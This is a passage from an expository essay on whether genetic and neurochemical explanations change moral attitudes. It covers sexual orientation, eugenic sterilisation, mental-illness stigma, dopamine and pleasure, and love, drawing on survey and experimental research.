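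In a better test, researchers would offer a long neuroscience course and choose the students by lottery from a larger pool of applicants. A year after the course, they could ask all the applicants to sentence the killer whose treatment had already worked. Greene and Cohen's argument implies that those who took the course would give him less time in prison than those who didn't. If several thousand students took it and their sentences matched the other applicants', it would be hard to keep claiming that people would blame less if they only knew more about the brain.

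## Do findings about genes change attitudes, or do attitudes decide how they are read?

Americans have had decades to absorb the claim that genes influence sexual orientation, so their attitudes are a good place to look for evidence that a finding about causes can change a whole population's moral views. In 1977, 13% of Americans told Gallup pollsters that people are born gay or lesbian. By 2015 the share was 51%, and most of the country had come to accept same-sex marriage.

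### What heritability means

*Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Researchers can estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings and the identical twins are more alike, genes probably explain the difference. The simplest method is to subtract the correlation between fraternal twins from the correlation between identical twins and double the result. If identical twins' test scores correlate at 0.7 and fraternal twins' at 0.5, heritability is 2 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 40%.

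This does not mean that genes produced 40% of any one person's score, or that the figure is fixed. Suppose the heights of the plants in a field have a variance (a measure of spread) of 100, with 30 due to genes and 70 due to uneven soil, so heritability is 30%. If the farmer evens out the soil until it contributes only 30, heritability rises to 50% (30 out of 60), though no plant's genes have changed. Similarly, giving all children equally good schools would tend to raise the heritability of exam results.

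A heritable trait can still be easy to change, as short sight is with glasses. Heritability within a group also does not explain differences between groups. If a farmer sows the same mixture of seed in two fields, and one has worse soil, the plants there will be shorter on average entirely because of the soil.

### The evidence on sexual orientation

Three studies between 1991 and 1993 started the modern public debate about the biology of homosexuality. Simon LeVay reported a difference between the brains of gay and straight men, Michael Bailey and Richard Pillard compared twins, and Dean Hamer and colleagues linked male homosexuality to part of the X chromosome. According to The Scientist's *The Science Of Sexuality Still Needs Social Science*, many scientists and laypeople thought genes were the whole explanation, though Hamer himself presented them as only part of it.

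*Large-scale GWAS reveals insights into the genetic architecture of same-sex sexual behavior* (Ganna, Verweij and colleagues, 2019) reported a far larger search. A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, checks a great many places where people's DNA differs for versions that are more common among people with some trait. This one covered 477,522 people, mostly in Britain and the United States, of whom 26,827 had had sex with someone of the same sex. It found five places linked to same-sex behaviour, each with a tiny effect. At one, 4.0% of men with one combination of versions reported same-sex behaviour, compared with 3.6% of men with another.

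Together, all the variants the researchers measured accounted for 8–25% of the differences between people in same-sex behaviour. Comparing relatives gave a heritability of 32%, with a margin of error from 11% to 54%. A score combining the variants explained less than 1% of the differences in other samples, so nobody could use it to tell whether a particular person is gay. The researchers found no sign of a special role for the X chromosome. Both the heritability of same-sex behaviour and the share of people reporting it had changed over time, which suggests that social conditions matter too.

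The study asked whether people had ever had a same-sex partner, so it put a woman with one such experience at university in the same group as a woman who has only ever loved women. Its results still make the idea of "the gay gene" untenable. They don't show that orientation is a choice, because people can't control some influences other than genes either. Scientific American quotes a 2016 review by Bailey and others that found considerably more evidence for nonsocial causes than for social ones, and nonsocial causes can include hormones before birth. Even a social cause need not involve choice, just as people don't choose their first language although it comes entirely from upbringing.

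### The case that the belief changed the attitude

In 2008 the political scientists Donald Haider-Markel and Mark Joslyn reported that believing sexual orientation has a genetic cause was the strongest predictor of support for gay rights in their survey data. They explained this with attribution theory, arguing that people who think nobody chooses to be gay have less reason to blame anyone for it. *Better understanding genetics can reduce stereotypical behavior, KU study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2016) describes their later survey of 1,010 adults. Most of those who believed in a genetic cause also thought orientation cannot change, and they held more favourable views of gay people. Joslyn called the belief a key factor in the progress of gay rights.

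Gallup's figures show the two trends side by side. All are percentages of American adults.

| Year | Born gay or lesbian | Upbringing and environment | Gay relations morally acceptable | Same-sex marriage should be valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 13 | 56 | – | – |
| 1996 | 31 | 40 | – | 27 |
| 2001 | 40 | 39 | 40 | – |
| 2011 | 40 | 42 | 56 | 53 |
| 2015 | 51 | 30 | 63 | 60 |
| 2019 | 49 | 32 | 63 | 63 |

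The belief that people are born gay and acceptance of gay relations both rose over the whole period, but they did not rise together in every decade. Between 2001 and 2011, the share who thought gay relations morally acceptable rose by 16 points, while the share who thought people are born gay was 40% in both years. Survey Center on American Life's *Born This Way* (2023) found that about half of Americans held the belief, as in 2015, but by then support for same-sex marriage had reached 71%. Acceptance can also fall without any influence from genetics. RealClearPolling's *Support for LGBTQ Issues Falls From Biden-Era High* (2026) puts support for same-sex marriage at 65%, with most of the decline since 2022 among Republicans.

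When Gallup asked supporters of same-sex marriage for their reasons in 2012, only 4% mentioned that gay people are born that way. About a third cited equal rights, and about another third cited love, happiness or personal choice. People don't always know why they hold an opinion, but these reasons would be just as good if orientation were a choice. Many people think the law should protect religious believers, even though they can change their religion, and few think a genetic tendency to violence makes violence acceptable.

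*A psychological account of the unique decline in anti-gay attitudes* (Kumar, Kodipady and Young, 2023) argues that the belief that sexual orientation is inborn was only part of the reason for the decline, and that personal contact also helped. Sexual orientation is easy to hide and occurs in every kind of family, so a father who opposes gay rights may learn that his daughter is gay. He then has to reconsider either his view of her or his opposition to gay rights. If he comes to accept that she is gay, he will feel pressure to be consistent and accept gay strangers too. White Americans seldom discover that a close relative is black, which may be why attitudes to race have changed more slowly.

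Gallup's figures fit this account. The share of Americans who said a friend, relative or co-worker had come out to them as gay rose from 56% in 2003 to 75% in 2013. But this is also a correlation, and people are more likely to come out to someone they expect to be kind.

### What happens when researchers supply the belief

The political scientists Elizabeth Suhay and Jeremiah Garretson tested the effect of the belief directly. They randomly divided a large, representative sample of Americans into three groups, according to American University's *Elizabeth Suhay's New Research Examines Attitudes on Gay Rights*. One group read one-sided information that sexual orientation comes from biology, another read that it comes from upbringing and personal choices, and a third read nothing.

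The information changed some people's beliefs about the causes of sexual orientation. It did not change their support for civil rights policies such as same-sex marriage, their judgements of whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, or their feelings toward gay people. Suhay said that the study needed repeating, but she advised activists to stop arguing about the science and instead tell people that others in their own social group support gay rights.

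Smaller experiments support the same conclusion. Medical Xpress' *'Born this way' beliefs may not be the key to reducing homophobia* (2016) describes how the psychologists Patrick Grzanka and Joe Miles came to doubt that believing people are born gay was the key to better attitudes. With two colleagues, they then tried to change several beliefs about orientation at once, since people may think both that gay people are born gay and that they are all alike. Their study, *Is Essentialism Essential?* (Fry, Grzanka and colleagues, 2020), randomly assigned 201 people to three conditions. Beliefs shifted, but the conditions did not differ in their effect on prejudice, and support for civil rights did not change.

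As in the free will experiments, a short text that changes a belief slightly can't be expected to change an attitude much, so these results don't rule out a slow effect from twenty years of news reports and television. But they make it hard to believe that the survey correlation comes mainly from people learning the science and then changing their minds about gay people.

### Motivated reasoning

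The correlation could also arise if people's attitudes determine which findings they accept. *Motivated reasoning* is interpreting evidence to fit what one already believes or wants. For example, a man who supports gay rights might read about LeVay's brain study and find it convincing, while his brother, who opposes gay rights, reads the same article and notices how few brains LeVay examined.

Suhay and Garretson found this pattern in twelve surveys from 1983 to 2004. In 1985 only about 20% of Americans said that people are born gay, and liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to say it. By 2000, after the studies of the early 1990s, the share had more than doubled among liberals but hardly moved among conservatives. Among liberals, the change also depended on education, as one would expect if educated people see more quickly which findings help their side. Similarly, in an experiment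 by Hoyt and colleagues, cited in *Born This Way?* (Lantos, Mole and Golec de Zavala, 2024), the experimental material strengthened liberals' belief that orientation can't change, but not conservatives'.

If supporters of a cause accept a finding more readily than opponents do, belief in the finding can correlate strongly with support even though no one's attitude has changed. In a hypothetical group of 100 supporters of gay rights and 100 opponents, 20 people on each side think that orientation is inborn, so half of these 40 believers support gay rights. Then a study convinces 30 more supporters but no opponents. Now 50 of the 70 believers (71%) support gay rights, compared with 50 of the 130 others (38%). A pollster who surveyed them only at this point might well conclude that the belief makes people tolerant. In a 2018 Gallup poll, 88% of those who thought people are born gay supported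 same-sex marriage, but only 34% of conservatives held that belief.

Suhay thinks beliefs about the origins of homosexuality and attitudes toward gay rights influenced each other. In a survey that questioned the same people repeatedly, those who said in 1993 that homosexuality cannot change were more supportive of gay rights three years later than those who called it a choice. Because the belief was recorded first, it is less likely that the later attitude caused it. But a third factor could still explain both, such as a gay friend who persuaded someone first about the science and later about marriage. *Attributions for sexual orientation vs. stereotypes* (2014) proposes another such factor, the belief that gay people violate important values. In its two studies, this belief accounted for much of the link between thinking orientation a choice and favouring discrimination.

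People can also accept a finding and draw the opposite moral from it. Falomir-Pichastor, Confino and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived Biological Bases of Sexual Orientation and Sexual Prejudice*, gave 118 heterosexual men in Switzerland a summary of research on genes, the brain and hormones before birth. Half read that gay and straight men differ biologically and that orientation therefore cannot be controlled. The rest read that they do not differ biologically and that orientation can be controlled or chosen.

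Less religious men who read about biological differences had warmer attitudes than those who read about similarities, while more religious men who read about differences had colder attitudes. On a hostility scale where the men averaged 2.8, the published results imply that men with the weakest religious beliefs would score about 1.9 after reading about differences and 3.3 after reading about similarities. Men a little above the middle of the religiosity scale would score about 3.3 after reading about differences and 2.7 after reading about similarities. The more religious men also tended to see orientation as *more* controllable after reading that it is biological, the opposite of what attribution theory predicts.

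An effect of more than one standard deviation from a short text is suspiciously large, especially in a small sample. The first study also had no group that read nothing, so the text about choice may have caused part of the difference. The second study added such a group and tested 280 people, 88 of them men. Less religious men again had warmer attitudes after reading about biological differences. More religious men no longer had significantly colder attitudes, but they were more likely to see homosexuality as a biological anomaly. The text made no significant difference to women's attitudes. The evidence that reading about biology can warm some men's attitudes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes others more hostile.

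The second study does suggest how both sides could use the same fact. "Biological" can mean natural, as left-handedness is, or defective, as a heart murmur is. Readers can't tell from a list of genes which comparison to make, and someone who already thinks homosexuality is wrong has a reason to compare it to a heart murmur.

### Why people credit genes for good traits

People read genetic findings selectively even when politics is not involved. In *Genetic Attributions and Perceptions of Naturalness Are Shaped by Evaluative Valence*, Lebowitz, Tabb and Appelbaum asked 249 American adults about a woman called Jane. Half read that she is kind and goes out of her way to help people, and half that she is mean and takes advantage of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group gave genes a larger role in her behaviour than the second (4.55 versus 3.49, an effect size of 0.59).

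An earlier series of six studies by the same researchers had found this difference for many kinds of good and bad conduct. They suspected that people want to hold wrongdoers responsible and so resist explanations that might excuse them, but this explained only a small part of the difference. When 600 other people read that Jane was either very attractive or very unattractive, or either very organised or very disorganised, they again attributed the good trait to genes more than the bad one (effect sizes of 0.52 for looks and 0.34 for being organised). A wish to hold people responsible can't explain this result, because hardly anyone blames a woman for being plain.

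Lebowitz and colleagues think that people see good traits as more natural, and natural traits as more genetic. In the first experiment, the kind Jane scored 6.12 for naturalness and the mean Jane 2.82. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not assign naturalness at random, so they can't be sure that seeing a trait as natural causes people to credit genes.

Whatever the cause, the answers are hard to reconcile with what heritability means. If genes help to explain why Jane is more organised than Ann, they equally help to explain why Ann is less organised than Jane. A small difference might be justified for looks, because accidents can more easily make someone less attractive than more attractive. The result means that people are least willing to believe genetic explanations of bad conduct, where attribution theory expects such explanations to do the most good.

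### Eugenic sterilisation

In the early twentieth century, ideas about heredity did change how Americans treated people, with terrible results. Eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. In 1924 Virginia passed a law allowing state institutions to sterilise inmates whom officials judged to have hereditary defects. The authorities chose a young woman, Carrie Buck, to test the law in court. Her foster parents had sent her to an institution for the "feeble-minded" after she became pregnant. She later said their nephew had raped her.

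Buck's mother was already in the same institution. The state argued that Buck's baby daughter was also defective, citing a social worker's remark that she did not look quite normal. The daughter later made her school's honour roll. Harry Laughlin, a leading eugenicist, gave evidence without having met the family, and placed them among the "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class" of Southern whites. Buck's own lawyer, a friend of the institution's managers, called no witnesses. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough," and the Supreme Court ruled against Buck by eight votes to one.

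The genetics of the time didn't support the policy, even for people who shared its aim. Many eugenicists thought that feeble-mindedness was recessive, so a child would have it only if they inherited a copy of the gene from each parent. Suppose that 100 people in every million have such a condition. Most copies of the gene are in healthy people who carry only one, so sterilising everyone with the condition for ten generations would reduce the number only from 100 to about 83. The geneticist Reginald Punnett published similar calculations in 1917, ten years before the ruling, but American states went on to sterilise more than 60,000 people. Nazi Germany, whose officials had studied the American laws, sterilised about 400,000.

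Contempt for poor and disabled people was much older than genetics, and it largely determined whom the states sterilised. But the supposed discoveries about heredity were more than an excuse, because they led people to act on that contempt in a new and crueller way. Someone who merely despised Carrie Buck might have locked her up, but only someone who thought her children would inherit her supposed defects had a reason to sterilise her. Ganna and colleagues had this kind of history in mind when they warned readers that people have long misused genetic results for social purposes.

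### Genes and redistribution

Findings about education and income now raise a similar question about the poor. In *The Bell Curve* (1994), Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued that intelligence is substantially heritable and increasingly decides who succeeds. Among other things, they wanted the American government to stop subsidising births among poor women. In *The Genetic Lottery* (2021), the psychologist Kathryn Paige Harden also thinks that genes affect how far people get in education. But she argues that nobody earns their genes, and that a fair society would do more for people with unlucky ones.

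Economists have found that people divide money between two strangers more equally when luck, rather than work, decided who earned more. Someone who counts genes as luck should therefore favour redistribution more after learning that genes affect income. But many people won't count genes as luck. They may see a surgeon's intelligence and diligence as part of who she is, and think she deserves her salary wherever those qualities came from. Lebowitz and colleagues' results suggest that people may also attribute the surgeon's diligence to genes and still blame a poor man for his disorganised life.

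Political views probably influence how people read genetic findings here too, but in the opposite direction. Suhay and the psychologist Toby Jayaratne found that American conservatives were more likely than liberals to use genes to explain differences between social classes, while liberals were more likely to use them to explain sexual orientation. Greater trust in genetics among liberals would not explain both results.

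### How to separate the two directions of cause

Giving people a text about genes tests only whether beliefs change attitudes. To test the other direction, researchers would have to change the attitudes of randomly chosen people and see whether those people then read the science differently.

Researchers could begin by measuring the beliefs and attitudes of several thousand people. A random half would spend an afternoon talking with a gay man about his work and family, and the rest would talk with someone about an unrelated subject. The man would not discuss why he is gay, since that might directly change beliefs about causes. A week later, half of each group would read evidence that orientation is largely inborn, and the other half would read about something else. The researchers would repeat the measurements immediately afterward and again six months later.

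If beliefs change attitudes, people who read the evidence should become more accepting, including those who had the unrelated conversation. If attitudes determine how people read evidence, those who met the gay man and came to feel more warmly toward gay people should find the evidence more convincing than those who didn't. Both could be true, and the experiment would show which effect is larger. It would need thousands of people because, as with free will, a small change in belief would probably produce an even smaller change in attitude.

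## Do biological explanations of mental disorder reduce stigma?

Someone can stop blaming a man for having schizophrenia and still not want him as a neighbour. Psychologists who study the stigma of mental illness therefore measure several attitudes separately. They ask how much people blame a patient for his condition, how dangerous they think he is, how pessimistic they are about his recovery, and how much *social distance* they want from him. Questions about social distance include whether people would work with him, live next door to him or accept him as an in-law. Most of the evidence suggests that a biological explanation doesn't improve or worsen all these attitudes together, so they probably don't come from one underlying feeling about patients.

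### The hope behind the campaigns

The US Congress named the 1990s the "Decade of the Brain", partly to show the public what brain research could do for them. In 1999 the Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, concluded that stigma was the main barrier to treatment and called scientific research "a potent weapon" against it. *“A Disease Like Any Other”?* (Pescosolido, Martin and colleagues, 2010) describes how official reports came to express the campaigners' hope that people would blame patients less if they understood the biology. Advertisements for psychiatric drugs spread a similar message, and advertising for the antidepressant Paxil cost more than $92 million in 2000. But the Surgeon General had also warned that, in most recent studies, greater public knowledge did not seem to have reduced stigma.

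### What the experiments found

*The ‘side effects’ of medicalization* (Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener, 2013) combined the results of 28 experiments on explanations of mental disorder based on genes, the brain or biology in general. These explanations made people blame patients less (*g* = −0.324) but also made them more pessimistic about recovery (*g* = 0.263). They also made patients seem more dangerous (*g* = 0.198), though Kvaale and colleagues caution that publication bias could have produced this result. They found no typical effect on how much social distance people wanted from patients.

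All of these effects are small. If one reader of a biological explanation and one reader of a different explanation were picked at random, the first would blame the patient less only about 59% of the time.

Loughman and Haslam later analysed only brain-based explanations, such as a chemical imbalance. They thought these might do less harm than genetic explanations, because people may know that brains can change. In the table, a positive number means more of the attitude.

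| Attitude | All biological explanations (*g*) | Brain only (*g*) | 95% confidence interval (brain only) | Experiments (brain only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | −0.32 | −0.24 | −0.73 to 0.26 | 4 |
| Pessimism about recovery | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.59 | 5 |
| Perceived danger | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.47 | 4 |
| Social distance | no typical effect | 0.22 | 0.01 to 0.43 | 3 |

Loughman and Haslam found that brain explanations did not significantly reduce blame, and they conclude that these explanations are at least as harmful as biological explanations in general. That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Their estimates draw on an average of four experiments each, compared with nearly fourteen in the earlier analysis. The interval for blame is so wide that it includes the earlier estimate of −0.32, so brain explanations may reduce blame as much as biological explanations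 in general do. The effect on social distance comes from three experiments and only just differs from zero. All seven experiments compared brain explanations with psychological or social ones, which may themselves have made people more hopeful.

Research on addiction has since confirmed that blame can change without the other attitudes. In the largest experiment that Thijssen and colleagues reviewed, 2,795 people read about someone addicted to alcohol or cocaine who either did or did not have a genetic predisposition. The predisposition reduced the odds of blaming the person by about a quarter, but it did not affect fear, perceived danger or the wish to avoid the person. Results for social distance conflict, as a genetic explanation reduced it in a 2021 experiment and increased it in a 2024 one.

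### The mixed-blessings model

Nick Haslam and Erlend Kvaale explain these results with their mixed-blessings model in *Biogenetic Explanations of Mental Disorder*. The model uses attribution theory to explain why people blame patients less, and essentialism, here the belief in a fixed inner defect, to explain why people also become more pessimistic and fearful.

The model can explain why social distance might stay the same while other attitudes change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each standard deviation of blame adds 0.2 standard deviations to the distance people want, and each standard deviation of perceived danger adds 0.4. The fall in blame would then reduce social distance by 0.065 (0.324 × 0.2), and the rise in perceived danger would increase it by 0.079 (0.198 × 0.4). The net increase would be about 0.01 standard deviations, too small for a typical experiment to detect. A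 researcher who measured only social distance would conclude that the explanation had no effect.

Perceived danger probably contributes more to stigma than blame does. Martin, Pescosolido and Tuch found in American survey data that people who expected violence from the mentally ill wanted more distance from them, but people who attributed the illness to bad character did not. The campaigns also had less blame to remove than their organisers supposed. In 1996, 31% of Americans who heard about a person with schizophrenia thought bad character was a likely cause, while 54% thought he was likely to be violent toward others.

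Some direct evidence suggests that people see biological causes as fixed. In 2014 Kemp, Lickel and Deacon gave depressed people a sham cheek-swab test. They told half that a shortage of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, had caused their depression, and the others that their serotonin was normal. Those told of a shortage were less hopeful of recovering and less confident that they could control their moods. Lebowitz, Ahn and Nolen-Hoeksema showed depressed people a short video explaining that the effects of genes and brain chemistry can change. Viewers who believed in biological causes became less pessimistic.

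These studies support the model's account of pessimism, but not its account of fear. People may instead fear a patient because they think he can't control himself. Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by describing to people a man whose strange behaviour comes from a brain infection that a week of antibiotics will cure. People should be fairly relaxed about him if they fear a fixed defect, but keep away from him until the week is over if they fear a loss of control.

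Pessimism and fear are beliefs about what will happen, and people who hold them may care about the patient as much as before.

### American attitudes from 1996 to 2018

While the campaigns were under way, national surveys in 1996, 2006 and 2018 sampled 1,438, 1,520 and 1,171 American adults. Interviewers read each respondent a short description of a fictional person who had the symptoms of schizophrenia, depression or alcohol dependence, or who had only everyday troubles. The description never named the condition.

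Biological explanations became more common in the first decade. The share of respondents who thought the person was mentally ill, and that a chemical imbalance or genetic problem was a likely cause, rose from 54% to 67% for depression, 76% to 86% for schizophrenia and 38% to 47% for alcohol dependence. No measure of stigma fell significantly for any of the three disorders. The share unwilling to live next door to the person with schizophrenia rose from 34% to 45%.

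*Trends in Public Stigma of Mental Illness in the US, 1996-2018* (Pescosolido, Halpern-Manners and colleagues, 2021) found that attitudes to depression improved only after 2006. Between 2006 and 2018, the share of people unwilling to work closely with a person with depression fell by 18 percentage points, and the share unwilling to have the person marry into their family fell by 14. The desire for social distance from people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence did not fall. From 1996 to 2018, the share who expected violence from a person with schizophrenia rose by 13 or 16 points (the article gives both figures).

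Pescosolido and colleagues warn against concluding that the biological message reduced stigma after a delay, because each survey sampled different people and so can't show whether those who adopted the biological view later became more accepting. A delayed effect should also have appeared for schizophrenia and alcohol dependence, since belief in biological causes had risen almost as much for those disorders.

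The improvement also looks too large to have come mainly from people adopting the biological view of depression. Between 1996 and 2006, that view gained 13 points, while refusals to work with a depressed person fell by 18. Even if everyone who adopted the view had gone from refusing to accepting, refusals would have fallen by only 13 points. Sampling error could explain the gap, but it's unrealistic to assume that everyone who accepted the biological explanation became willing to work with a depressed person. The biological view could have caused most of the improvement only if it also influenced people who didn't hold it, for instance by changing what their friends thought it decent to say.

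In both 1996 and 2006, people who held the biological view were no more accepting than others. *"A Disease Like Any Other"?* reports 42 comparisons, covering seven measures of stigma, three conditions and two years. People with the biological view showed significantly more stigma in 12 and significantly less in none. Five of the 12 concerned the fear that the person would harm himself, a realistic worry about someone with severe depression and not necessarily a prejudice. The other seven are harder to excuse; in 2006, for example, people with the biological view of depression were 19 points more likely to expect the depressed person to be violent toward others.

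The surveys can't rule out that biological explanations did a little harm. In 2006, people who held the biological view of depression were 10 percentage points more likely to refuse to work with the depressed person, though chance could explain that difference. If the view caused all of it, a 13-point rise in the share of people holding the view would have increased refusals by only 1.3 points (0.13 × 10). Fewer than 700 people heard about depression in the first two surveys combined, too few to detect such a small change. The timing is therefore strong evidence against a large benefit, but it is consistent with the small harms found in experiments.

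### What else might have changed attitudes to depression

The same difference between disorders has appeared elsewhere. *Time trends in public stigma* (Schomerus, 2025) reviews evidence from several countries and finds that attitudes have softened toward depression, changed little toward addiction and worsened toward schizophrenia. Biological explanations are unlikely to have caused this difference, because people apply them to all three disorders.

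*Changes in mental illness stigma over 30 years* suggests that Germans came to see depression as closer to their own lives. Celebrities talked about having it, and people increasingly called it "burnout", which connects it with ordinary work stress. Schomerus, Schindler and colleagues looked for this change in surveys of 2,455 Germans in 2011 and 3,042 in 2020 (*Changes in continuum beliefs for depression and schizophrenia in the general population*, 2022). They asked whether people agreed that a patient's problems differ from everyone else's only in degree, which is called a *continuum belief*. Agreement rose from 43% to 46% for depression and fell from 26% to 20% for schizophrenia.

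Essentialism would predict that continuum beliefs reduce rejection, because someone who differs from us only in degree isn't a different kind of person. But a rise of three points is too small to explain much, and Americans seem at first to have moved the other way. Between 1996 and 2006, the share who saw depression as part of the normal ups and downs of life fell from 78% to 67%. Continuum beliefs therefore don't explain why American attitudes to depression improved when they did, though they may help explain why people treat depression and schizophrenia differently.

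Recent surveys have had mixed results on whether people who believe in biological causes are more accepting. *Lifestyle causal beliefs are associated with higher personal and perceived stigma* (Scholze, Reich and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 5,000 Germans about depression. People who believed more strongly in biological causes showed slightly less stigma (0.38 points less for each standard deviation of belief, on a scale from 0 to 36). People who blamed an unhealthy lifestyle showed more stigma, as attribution theory predicts. Personal experience was associated with a much larger difference, with people diagnosed with depression scoring about five points lower than those who had no contact with it.

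By contrast, *Public endorsement of social explanations for mental illness* (Huggard and O'Connor, 2025) found that belief in biological explanations was associated with more stigma among 500 people in Britain and Ireland. The survey covered schizophrenia, post-traumatic stress disorder and anorexia as well as depression, which may explain the difference. Neither survey can show cause and effect, and the German result is too small for campaigners to expect much from it.

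### Clinicians' empathy

Mental health professionals know more about the brain than the public does, so they might interpret biological explanations more sensibly. *Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians' empathy* (Lebowitz and Ahn, 2014) tested this in three studies with 132, 105 and 106 American clinicians, including psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers. The clinicians read about patients with conditions such as depression and social phobia. One patient's condition was explained by genes and brain chemistry, and another's by life events such as bullying. The clinicians then rated how well words such as "warm" and "compassionate" described their feelings toward each patient.

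Clinicians both with and without medical training felt less empathy for patients whose symptoms were explained biologically. In the third study, every patient's history mentioned both biological and psychosocial causes, and empathy was still lower when the biological causes predominated. Clinicians also expected psychotherapy to help less when the explanation was biological.

These studies are better evidence than most that an explanation can affect a value and not only factual beliefs, because they measured empathy, which is closer to caring about someone than a prediction about his recovery is. But Lebowitz and Ahn didn't include a group that read the symptoms without an explanation, because such a group would have known less about the patients. So the biological explanations may not have reduced empathy at all. The life stories may have increased it instead, since a story about a bullied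 child would make most readers more sympathetic and a sentence about serotonin would not. The two kinds of explanation upset clinicians about equally in most comparisons, which suggests that the life stories weren't simply more disturbing, but a story can arouse sympathy without upsetting the reader.

A recent trial comes closer to providing the missing baseline, though it measured other attitudes. In *Clinicians' attitudes to evolutionary versus genetic explanations for anxiety* (Hunt, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026), 171 clinicians in Britain and Ireland answered questions before and after a half-hour talk on either the genetics of anxiety or its evolution. The evolutionary talk included the idea that negative emotions can be useful. Attitudes tended to improve after the evolutionary talk and worsen after the genetic one. The clinicians also thought the evolutionary explanation would be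 far more useful to patients. The difference in their optimism about recovery was less certain, with an odds ratio of 1.58 and an interval from 0.71 to 3.46, where 1 means no difference.

Both talks were about biology, so a biological explanation need not make clinicians more pessimistic. It may matter more whether the explanation presents a patient's fear as a fault or as a normal response that has become too strong. That would fit experiments by Plunkett and colleagues, in which people found it reassuring that a belief came from a brain mechanism working as it evolved to. But it is easier to see how anxiety could be useful than how hearing voices could be, so this kind of explanation may help least with schizophrenia, where attitudes have been getting worse.

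## Does explaining pleasure and love by chemistry make people value them less?

Psychiatric campaigns used brain chemistry to explain other people's illnesses. Journalists also use it to explain things readers value in their own lives, such as good food and falling in love. A reader told that her pleasures are "only dopamine" may wonder whether they are worth much, though dopamine turned out not to produce pleasure.

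### Wanting and liking

Dopamine is a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. By the 1980s, neuroscientists knew that certain dopamine pathways were important for reward, including reward from drugs, and most thought that dopamine produced the pleasure. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), Robinson and Berridge recall believing this too, until Berridge's experiments on rats changed their minds.

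Berridge judged the rats' pleasure by their faces. Rats, much like babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. To test whether dopamine produces pleasure, Berridge and his colleagues used a poison to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never ate or drank of their own accord, and they pursued no other reward. But when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, they showed the normal signs of enjoying it. Stimulating the dopamine system in other rats made them keener to get food but didn't make them seem to enjoy it more.

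Robinson and Berridge distinguish *wanting*, which dopamine produces, from *liking*, which is the pleasure itself. A rat's face may not show what it feels, but people can report their pleasure. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, rated sugar and milkshakes as highly as other people did, even when they were apathetic about such things.

The distinction could explain why some people crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more. In vulnerable people, repeated use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to reminders of the drug, and the change can last for years. People can even want something without noticing that they do. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They insisted that both buttons gave them a placebo, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

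### What happened to the value of pleasure

These findings show that people had used the word "reward" for two different things, not that pleasure is unreal. What they imply for a person's values depends on which of the two she cared about.

A woman who values pleasure has learned that her desires are a worse guide to it than she thought. She may reach for her phone all evening and enjoy very little of what she finds there. She still values pleasure for its own sake, but now has a reason to look for it elsewhere. The discovery is a harder problem for a man who thinks a good life consists of getting what one wants, because the cocaine users got what they "wanted" and it did them no good that they could detect. He could decide that only considered desires count, but that would add a condition to his original value. Someone who valued reward as a single thing has to decide whether to keep valuing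 both wanting and pleasure, like Yudkowsky's people who valued the heat of chillies and the heat of a fireplace as one.

The history of dopamine also shows how value translation can go wrong. Suppose a doctor in 1985 wanted her patients to enjoy their lives, and restated this as wanting their dopamine levels to be high. The best theory of the time supported this translation, but acting on it would have led her to make her patients crave things. She could discover the mistake only if she kept asking them whether they enjoyed their lives. If she had stopped valuing enjoyment and valued only high dopamine, the later experiments would have given her no reason to change course.

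The split also weakens Ngo's worry that someone with accurate expectations would rarely feel happy. Dopamine cells often respond more to a cue that predicts a reward than to the reward itself, but if dopamine isn't pleasure, people could still enjoy a reward they fully expected.

### Explaining a belief and explaining love

Some experiments suggest that explaining a thing makes people value it less, at least when the thing is a belief. Preston and Epley (2005), in *Explanations Versus Applications*, proposed that people value a belief more if it explains many other things, and less if other things explain it. Three experiments with scientific and religious beliefs supported this. On this account, a believer should value her belief in God more after listing what God's existence would explain, and less after listing reasons why people believe in God.

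It isn't clear that the same would happen with love. Beliefs are partly for explaining things, so a belief that itself needs explaining may seem less valuable, but people don't love their husbands in order to explain anything. A woman who thinks destiny brought her and her husband together might value that belief less after reading about brain chemistry, and still love him as much as before.

There is little direct evidence on whether explaining love by chemistry makes people value it less. In 2005 Arthur Aron, Helen Fisher, Lucy Brown and colleagues published brain scans of people who were in love. ScienceBlog reports that all of them showed activity in regions involved in reward and motivation, but no consistent pattern of emotion. Aron concluded that romantic love is probably best described as a motivation. In Robinson and Berridge's terms, it may therefore involve a lot of wanting, which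 would fit the common experience of longing for someone without enjoying their company. WHYY's *Looking for love deep in the brain* mentions headlines that compared falling in love to smoking crack cocaine. The scans don't show whether anyone who read those headlines came to care less about love.

Writers on the subject mostly expect love to survive a chemical explanation. Nachev, in *Love*, accepts that love rests on physical processes, but compares calling it "just" brain chemistry to calling Shakespeare "just" words. A philosopher at AskPhilosophers imagines Mercutio telling Romeo that his passion is only serotonin. Romeo finds this interesting but still waits to climb up to Juliet's balcony. Most lovers would probably react the same way, but this is an untested intuition.

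The kind of explanation may matter too. If people judge love the way Plunkett and colleagues' participants judged beliefs, learning that a healthy brain produces it should not trouble them. The comparison with crack cocaine might trouble them more, because it likens love to a malfunction.

### The experience machine

A person can understand the chemistry of love and still not know whether she values the feeling or the man she loves. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a thought experiment, quoted in a University of Notre Dame lecture handout, that could help her find out. He imagined that neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives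 feel from the inside.

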